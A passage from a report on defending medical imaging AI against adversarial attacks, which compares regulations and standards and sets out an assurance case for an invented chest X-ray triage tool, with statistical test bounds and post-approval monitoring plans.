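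The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the latest edition of its AI 100-2 report in March 2025. The report classifies attacks on machine learning, including evasion, poisoning and attacks on privacy, and reviews the defences against each. It identifies adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification as the defences that have held up best against evasion. It also discusses the need to test defences against attackers who adapt to them. NIST wrote the report to provide a common vocabulary rather than to set requirements, and a manufacturer can't be certified against it.

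Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, are preparing a cybersecurity standard for AI systems, prEN 18282. It could have more practical effect than the others. If the Commission cites the finished standard in the Official Journal, a device that follows it is legally presumed to meet the matching requirements of the AI Act. The standard would stay voluntary, but notified bodies would probably treat it as the normal way to comply with Article 15. The Commission proposed the postponement partly because this and related standards were delayed.

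The FDA's guidance also cites IEC TR 80001-2-9, a technical report on security assurance cases for medical devices on hospital networks, but only in a footnote on labelling. With this report, regulators and manufacturers already have a published format for arguing that a device is secure.

### The requirements compared

In this table, "threshold" means a minimum level of robustness.

| Document | Binding on device makers in December 2026? | Names adversarial attacks? | Sets a threshold? | Requires adaptive testing? | Mentions unseen attacks? |
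|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 524B | Yes, for cyber devices | No | No | No | No |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, 2026 | No | No | No | No | Only "unknown future vulnerabilities" in general |
| FDA draft on AI devices, 2025 | No | Yes, as model evasion | No | No | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet | Yes | No, but Article 9 makes the maker set one | No | No |
| EU Medical Device Regulation | Yes | No | No | No | No |
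| UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 | Yes, in Great Britain | No | No | No | No |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | No | Mainly covers input changes, whatever their cause | No | No | No, but a proof covers every change in its region |
| IEC 81001-5-1 | No | No | No | No | No |
| ANSI/AAMI SW96 | No | Left to its companion, CR515 | No | No | No |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No | Yes | No | Discusses it | Discusses the limits of known defences |
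| prEN 18282 | No, in preparation | Expected, to support Article 15 | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |

The documents that bind device makers today do not mention adversarial attacks, although general duties to manage risk and maintain security can cover them. Two manufacturers with similar devices can therefore do very different amounts of testing and both claim to comply.

Regulators and standards bodies have better reason to omit thresholds for robust accuracy than to omit adaptive tests. A single minimum would make little sense across devices, because a model that sorts a radiologist's worklist carries different risks from one that acts alone. But testers can do adaptive testing on any device, by designing an attack against its particular defence.

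### What cleared devices disclose

Hospitals can read a public FDA summary for most devices the agency authorises, but these summaries have often left out information more basic than how a product performs under attack. In 2021 Eric Wu and colleagues reviewed the public documents for 130 medical AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. For 126 of them, the reported evaluations used only data collected before the evaluation began, and 93 had no publicly reported evaluation at more than one site.

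That review did not examine adversarial testing, and there seems to be no published count of cleared devices that report it. If a device's public summary doesn't include a test result, that is also weak evidence that nobody ran the test, because penetration test reports go to the FDA as part of the application, and public summaries leave out trade secrets and confidential commercial information.

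The 2025 draft would improve these summaries, but the contents it recommends for them still do not include the results of attacks. The FDA recommends that each summary state how the device uses AI, what class of model it contains, which data the developers used, how uncertain its predictions are and how the manufacturer will update it. The draft also offers an optional "model card", a short standard description of the model's performance and limits.

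Buyers can get some security information in other ways. The February 2026 guidance suggests that labelling include a device's network ports, software components, logging and secure settings, and it mentions a standard disclosure form manufacturers can give hospitals. These details help a hospital's IT staff protect the network around a model, but none of the guidance's examples would show how often the model still gives the right answer when an altered scan reaches it.

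Article 13 of the AI Act would go further by requiring the instructions for a high-risk system to state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity that the maker tested and that users can expect, along with known circumstances that could affect them. A European hospital would then have a robustness figure for each device, but it would still need to ask which attacks were used in the test, because the article doesn't require makers to test against the same ones.

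## What an assurance case for unseen attacks could require

In an assurance case, a manufacturer would have to state which attacks its testers used, why those attacks matter for the device's intended use, and what protects patients if a different attack succeeds. Engineers have published methods for building such arguments about machine learning, but they designed them mostly for accidents and unusual conditions rather than attackers.

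### Published methods

AMLAS, developed at the University of York, is a general method for arguing that a machine-learning model is safe. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. Decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the model has to meet.
2. Turn them into measurable requirements, such as a minimum sensitivity.
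3. Collect data that suit those requirements.
4. Train the model and record the reasons for each choice.
5. Verify the model with independent tests, mathematical proofs or both.
6. Install the model, test it within the full system and monitor it.

At each stage, developers fill in a template that links a claim to narrower claims, assumptions and evidence. They also have to consider the people around the model. If a clinician checks every result, the model can meet a lower standard, unless the clinician has come to trust it too much.

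Hawkins and colleagues define robustness as performing well on inputs that resemble but differ from the training data, and give flooded roads and failed sensors as examples. A developer could test thoroughly for such conditions without ever running an attack. They treat a security requirement as a safety requirement only if it affects how dangerous the model's output could be. A requirement to guard against X-rays altered to hide a collapsed lung would qualify.

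Two of their points apply to attacks with little change. They advise keeping verification data from the developers, and a manufacturer can likewise withhold some families of attack from them. They also warn that a proof about tiny pixel changes on one image is little help to users in judging how well the model works in rain. A manufacturer with a certificate should therefore explain which real alterations to an X-ray the certificate covers.

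Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied AMLAS to a model that recommends drug and fluid doses for sepsis in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. They began with four hazards, such as leaving a patient with low blood pressure almost untreated. In records covering 984,269 decision points, clinicians had made one of these unsafe choices 21,489 times. The original model would have done so 20,079 times, and a version retrained with penalties for unsafe choices 18,929 times, 12% less often than the clinicians. The method produced a measurable improvement, but doctors don't agree on exactly what counts as low blood pressure, and the study included no deliberate attacks on the model.

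In *Towards Developing Safety Assurance Cases for Learning-Enabled Medical Cyber-Physical Systems*, Bagheri, Lamp and colleagues (2022) built on AMLAS to develop a safety case for an artificial pancreas, which predicts blood glucose and adjusts insulin. They argue that the dosing algorithm is safe if the predictions are accurate, then argue separately that the predictions are accurate. They left the claim about safe integration into the device undeveloped. An attacker who falsifies the glucose readings could break the assumption of accurate predictions that connects the two arguments, so a security case would have to develop the integration claim.

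Other researchers start from the attacker. *Developing Assurance Cases for Adversarial Robustness and Regulatory Compliance in LLMs* (2024) assumes some attacks on language models will succeed, so it proposes treating each new attack as a challenge to the assurance case, which the developer answers by re-evaluating the defences. Hallajiyan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *SAMD*, automated the earlier step of identifying possible attacks. Their tool maps a device's components and treats each one as a possible route for false data to reach the model. On five FDA-cleared devices, it wrote attack scenarios with 95.3% accuracy, each in less than 192 seconds. Only 63.2% of the known vulnerabilities it retrieved were correct matches, so a security engineer would still have to check its output.

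### An invented triage tool

The following example shows how a manufacturer could combine these ideas. The tool, the hospital and all the pass marks are invented.

**Intended use.** The tool checks adult chest X-rays from a hospital's four fixed scanners for collapsed lungs. About four of the 200 X-rays taken each day show one. The tool moves suspected cases to the front of a radiologist's list, which is otherwise in order of arrival. On a normal day it moves about 13 X-rays forward, most of them false alarms. A radiologist reads every X-ray, and the hospital's limit is four hours from scan to reading.

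**Defences.** Software checks the scanner's digital signature before the model receives an image. A classifier trained on L∞ and L2 attacks then labels many noisy copies of the image, and the tool uses the most common label. If the vote is close, or if a detector fitted to clean X-rays flags the image as unusual, the tool abstains and moves the X-ray to the front of the queue.

The threat model assumes an attacker who can alter images on the hospital network, knows every defence and has bought a copy of the product to practise on. The attacker wants either to hide one patient's collapsed lung or to fill the front of the list with false alarms. *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems* (2024) examined FDA-authorised devices for risks from the equipment connected to them. The manufacturer should likewise consider the image archive and the hospital's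 workstations, even though other companies make them. The threat model excludes malware inside the scanner, stolen signing keys and poisoned training data, and the case names the person responsible for each of these risks.

**Harm from a missed finding.** A patient whose collapsed lung is missed may wait up to four hours instead of a few minutes, and the condition can become life-threatening in that time. The danger grows if radiologists start to assume X-rays lower on the list are normal.

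Many false findings could make the tool worse than having no tool, because they would delay genuine cases. Each one takes the radiologist about three minutes, so a hundred queued ahead of a genuine case would delay it by about five hours, which is longer than the hospital's limit.

The main claim is that no attack within the threat model makes a patient with a collapsed lung wait more than four hours for a reading. This claim could hold even if an attack fools the classifier. The manufacturer could not support the stronger claim that the tool finds collapsed lungs under every attack, because no certificate or test covers every possible attack.

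### Matching the evidence to the claims

In this table, the tool misses an X-ray if it shows a collapsed lung and the tool neither moves it forward nor abstains.

| Claim | Evidence | Pass mark | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered files do not reach the model | Testers send altered, unsigned and wrongly signed files through the hospital's own systems | The software withholds all 300 | Changes made before signing |
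| Very small changes do not alter the answer | Certificates for the complete voting system | 60% of collapsed lungs found with a certified L2 radius of at least 0.5 | The other 40%, and all larger changes |
| Protection extends beyond the training attacks | Warping, compression and generated texture, withheld until the design is final | At most 20% missed when the tester picks the worst of the three for each X-ray | Families that nobody tested |
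| The defences work against someone who knows them | An outside team attacks the complete system for six weeks | At most 30% missed | A more skilled team, or more time |
| The tool works for every patient group | Unattacked X-rays from several hospitals, by age, sex, ethnicity and scanner | 90% sensitivity overall, with a lower 95% limit of at least 85% in each group | Groups with few cases |
| Patients are safe when the tool fails | Drills in which staff switch it off or testers flood the list | Arrival order restored in five minutes, and no wait over four hours | Nights with too few staff |

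AMLAS lists three sources for pass marks: the performance of an existing system, published standards, and the views of experts and users. The four-hour limit comes from the first, since it is based on the service the hospital already provides without the tool.

Pass marks much stricter than 20% and 30% would be hard to meet. When Levy and colleagues attacked five medical defences with full knowledge of them, every classifier kept fewer than a quarter of its answers correct. If the outside team exceeds 30%, the manufacturer has to withdraw that claim. The main claim can still hold, because the signature check and the four-hour limit don't depend on the classifier. A version of the tool that cleared normal X-rays without a radiologist would have no such backup, so its classifier would have to withstand informed attackers. The published tests give little reason to think that a manufacturer could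 show this today.

The withheld attacks should suit the device. *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* argues for this and notes that many biomedical applications have no agreed minimum level of safety. Compression is a sensible attack to withhold for the triage tool because hospital software often compresses images.

Testers should also record how large and how visible each successful change was. Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) recommend this in *Beyond Attack Success Rate* because two attacks can succeed equally often even if a radiologist would notice only one of them. The recommendation doesn't depend on the success rates they measured, which are not a good guide to medical models because they used networks trained on everyday photographs without adapting them to the medical tasks.

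The clean-accuracy test needs enough patients in each group. Suppose the tool finds 92% of collapsed lungs in every group. With 400 cases in a group, the lower 95% confidence limit is about 89%, which passes. With only 50 cases, it is about 81%, which fails. The manufacturer should collect more cases or exclude the group from the intended use, not lower the pass mark. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* warns that a high overall score can hide poor performance on rare forms of a disease.

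Finally, the drills should include radiologists reading X-rays as they would on a normal day. According to *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, AMLAS and a similar template for diagnostic AI do not fully address how clinicians and AI work together. The hospital could give radiologists X-rays showing collapsed lungs that the tool missed, and measure how many they find and how long they take. If they miss more than they would without the tool, the four-hour limit offers less protection than the case assumes.

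### What 300 trials without a failure can prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this probability is below 5%. The largest p that remains is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If 300 trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.994%. Dividing 3 by the number of failure-free trials gives a good approximation of this bound. Bounding the rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. A single failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound to about 1.6%, and the testers would need 473 trials in total, with only that one failure, to bring it back to 1%.

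The trials also have to be independent. If testers make ten altered versions of each of 30 X-rays, and the ten versions of each X-ray tend to succeed or fail together, the test has closer to 30 independent trials than 300. The bound is then about 9.5%.

The bound applies only to attacks drawn in the same way as the test attacks. Suppose testers pick attacks at random from a large collection, and the tool always fails against one type, which makes up 0.5% of the collection, but resists all the others. The chance that 300 trials produce no failures is 22% (0.995³⁰⁰). The testers would then be right to conclude that the tool fails on less than 1% of such random attacks. But an attacker who finds the one type that works will use it every time and always succeed.

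A better test uses each X-ray once, tries every attack in the collection on it, and counts a failure if any attack succeeds. Three hundred X-rays without a failure would then bound the success rate of an attacker who can choose any attack in the collection. If the manufacturer wants a separate 1% bound for each of three families, with 95% confidence that all three bounds hold, it needs 408 X-rays without a failure for each family.

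None of these designs covers an attack outside the collection. Future attackers don't choose their attacks at random, and they can read about the test and look for something it left out. Sampling therefore can't justify a claim such as "99% safe against unseen attacks". The manufacturer can report a bound for the tested attacks and give its reasons for expecting some protection against others.

A perfect score is also more realistic for some claims than for others. Working signature software should reject every altered file. A classifier under adaptive attack will almost certainly fail sometimes, so the outside team should report a measured failure rate with a confidence interval. For example, if the team fools the tool on 60 of 300 X-rays, the rate is 20% and the interval runs from about 16% to 25%. That interval applies only to this team's attacks on similar X-rays, and a better team might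 fool the tool much more often.

### After approval

Hawkins and colleagues require developers to repeat the deployment stage for every update. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), the later journal version of AMLAS, distinguishes online from offline monitoring. Online monitoring checks the model's performance while it runs and can switch to a fallback. Offline monitoring checks whether the original safety requirements still make sense. When AMLAS was applied to a prostate cancer tool, for example, a hazard emerged during deployment that nobody had identified at the design stage. The tool could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue.

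Daily counts of the X-rays that the triage tool moves forward would reveal some attacks. The tool normally moves 13 a day, so the hospital could have the system automatically return to arrival order if the count reached 40. An attacker who stayed just below that number could still add about 80 minutes of reading ahead of a genuine case, but that delay fits within the four-hour limit.

Counts would not reveal an attack on a single patient. To catch such an attack, staff could rerun the tool whenever a radiologist finds a collapsed lung that it missed, using both the received copy of the image and the scanner's original. If the tool finds the collapsed lung in the original but misses it again in the received copy, someone may have altered the file. At 90% sensitivity, the tool misses about three cases a week, so the extra work is manageable.

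The case should also fix in advance what happens when something changes. These time limits are again invented.

| Event | Immediate response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual number of alarms or signature failures | Hospital restores arrival order | Tool stays off until staff find the cause |
| Researchers publish an attack that works on similar models | Manufacturer tests it on the tool | 7 days to test, 30 days to update if the tool fails |
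| A signing key leaks | Hospital stops using the tool on that scanner's images | Until the scanner has a new key |
| The model, a detector threshold or a scanner changes | Manufacturer repeats the affected tests | Before clinical use |
| A year passes without an adaptive test | A new outside team attacks the system | 60 days |

The hospital should withdraw the tool if the manufacturer misses a deadline, stops supporting the product or cannot restore the required sensitivity. Someone at the hospital needs the authority to do this without the manufacturer's consent. In its guidance, NHS Digital asks manufacturers and hospitals to agree who monitors a model and who manages changes to it. Withdrawal is easy only while the hospital can manage without the tool. If the hospital cuts radiologists' hours because the tool seems to work, the fallback may no longer meet the four-hour limit, so the drills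 have to continue.

### Updating a model for a new attack

A 30-day limit is useful only if the manufacturer can repair the model in that time without losing its protection against older attacks. Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025) studied this problem on everyday photographs in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*. They define success using two limits on the model's loss. The stricter limit normally applies to known attacks, and the looser one applies during a grace period after the defender learns of a new attack.

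An assurance case could use the same structure. The triage tool might have to find 70% of collapsed lungs under known attacks in normal times, and 40% during a 30-day grace period after the defender discovers a new attack. But someone may have been using the new attack for months before the defender discovers it.

Dai and colleagues first train a network on one attack, then fine-tune it briefly whenever they add another. At both stages they add a penalty to the loss:

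penalty = λ · average over images of [ max over x′ in N(x) of ‖h(x′) − h(x)‖₂ ]

Here h(x) is the list of scores the network gives the classes, N(x) is the perturbation set of the attack in use, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty discourages the network from letting an attack shift its scores, even when the predicted class stays the same. Dai and colleagues prove that the gap between the average losses under two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the average largest shifts under each, plus a term for sampling error. Unlike the earlier bound of Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal, this one doesn't require one perturbation set to contain the other. A developer still can't calculate the bound for an attack that nobody has discovered, because it depends on how far that attack shifts the scores.

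On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised the accuracy of a network trained only on L2 attacks from 2.1% to 48.2% under StAdv, an unseen attack that shifts pixels slightly. Clean accuracy fell from 91.2% to 89.4%, and training time doubled to 17.2 hours. The researchers then added three attacks, one at a time.

| Attacks known so far, accuracy (%) | No attack | L∞ | Worst known attack for each image | Worst of all four for each image | Hours for this step |
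|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | 89.4 | 34.0 | 69.8 | 31.3 | 17.2 |
| L2, StAdv | 86.0 | 15.4 | 55.8 | 15.3 | 3.5 |
| L2, StAdv, L∞ | 86.6 | 36.6 | 35.7 | 35.5 | 2.9 |
| All four, including colour changes | 87.6 | 36.4 | 34.9 | 34.9 | 3.4 |

The first update shows why re-testing has to include withheld attacks. Training the network to resist StAdv more than halved its accuracy under L∞ attacks, which it had not yet been trained on. A manufacturer that tested only the two known attacks would have measured 55.8% accuracy and might have released the update, even though an attacker able to choose any of the four attacks could have reduced accuracy to 15.3%.

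The whole sequence took 26.9 hours. Training a new network on the worst of the four attacks took 61.1 hours and gave slightly better worst-case accuracy, 37.4%. On the two other image collections, training from scratch outperformed fine-tuning. Dai and colleagues say it is unclear which approach is best in general, and they did not test medical images. For a hospital, the difference in training time may hardly matter. Fine-tuning took about three hours, while repeating the clinical and adaptive tests could take weeks, so testing time would probably determine how long the grace period has to be.

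### Objections

An assurance case is expensive. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* used AMLAS for a car's emergency braking system and reports that AMLAS alone produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. The attack tests would add to that. Small manufacturers might leave the market or copy a template without thinking. They could share some of the cost by paying jointly for a collection of withheld attacks and an outside test team. Starting with the signature check and the drills also makes sense, because they address many kinds of attack at once and don't require retraining the model.

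Losing clean accuracy can do more harm than the attacks. The example hospital sees about 1,460 collapsed lungs a year. If adversarial training lowers sensitivity by one percentage point, the tool will miss about 15 more a year. If a successful attack does the same harm as an ordinary miss, the training has to stop more than 15 attacks a year to prevent more harm than it causes. An eight-point loss, like the one in the CIFAR-10 results for L∞ training, would raise that number to about 117. Without evidence that attacks are nearly that common, the hospital should prefer defences that don't reduce clean accuracy, and accept adversarial training only if the reduction is very small. The calculation would change if one attack could affect many hospitals at once, or if criminals began to target individual patients.

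A long document full of evidence can also create false confidence. But *Artificial intelligence in health care* quotes the Health Foundation, a British charity, as saying that writing a safety case helps to expose hidden assumptions and makes them easier to challenge. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on who reviews the case. The hospital could pay a reviewer to look for ways in which the main claim might be false, and require the manufacturer to publish the tests its tool failed. The manufacturer should also state which result would make it withdraw each claim, as with the 30% limit for the adaptive test.

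Publishing all this could help attackers, because a list of tested attacks also shows what the testers left out, and a detector's exact threshold shows how far an attacker can go without being detected. But the attacker in the threat model has already bought the product, so a case that depends on keeping the product's design secret would be weak. A reasonable compromise is to publish the attack families, budgets and results, and to give regulators and hospitals the full case in confidence. The manufacturer could withhold working attack images and unrepaired weaknesses from the public version until hospitals have installed the update. Hospitals would still need to know about a serious weakness immediately, so that they can switch the tool off until the update is installed.
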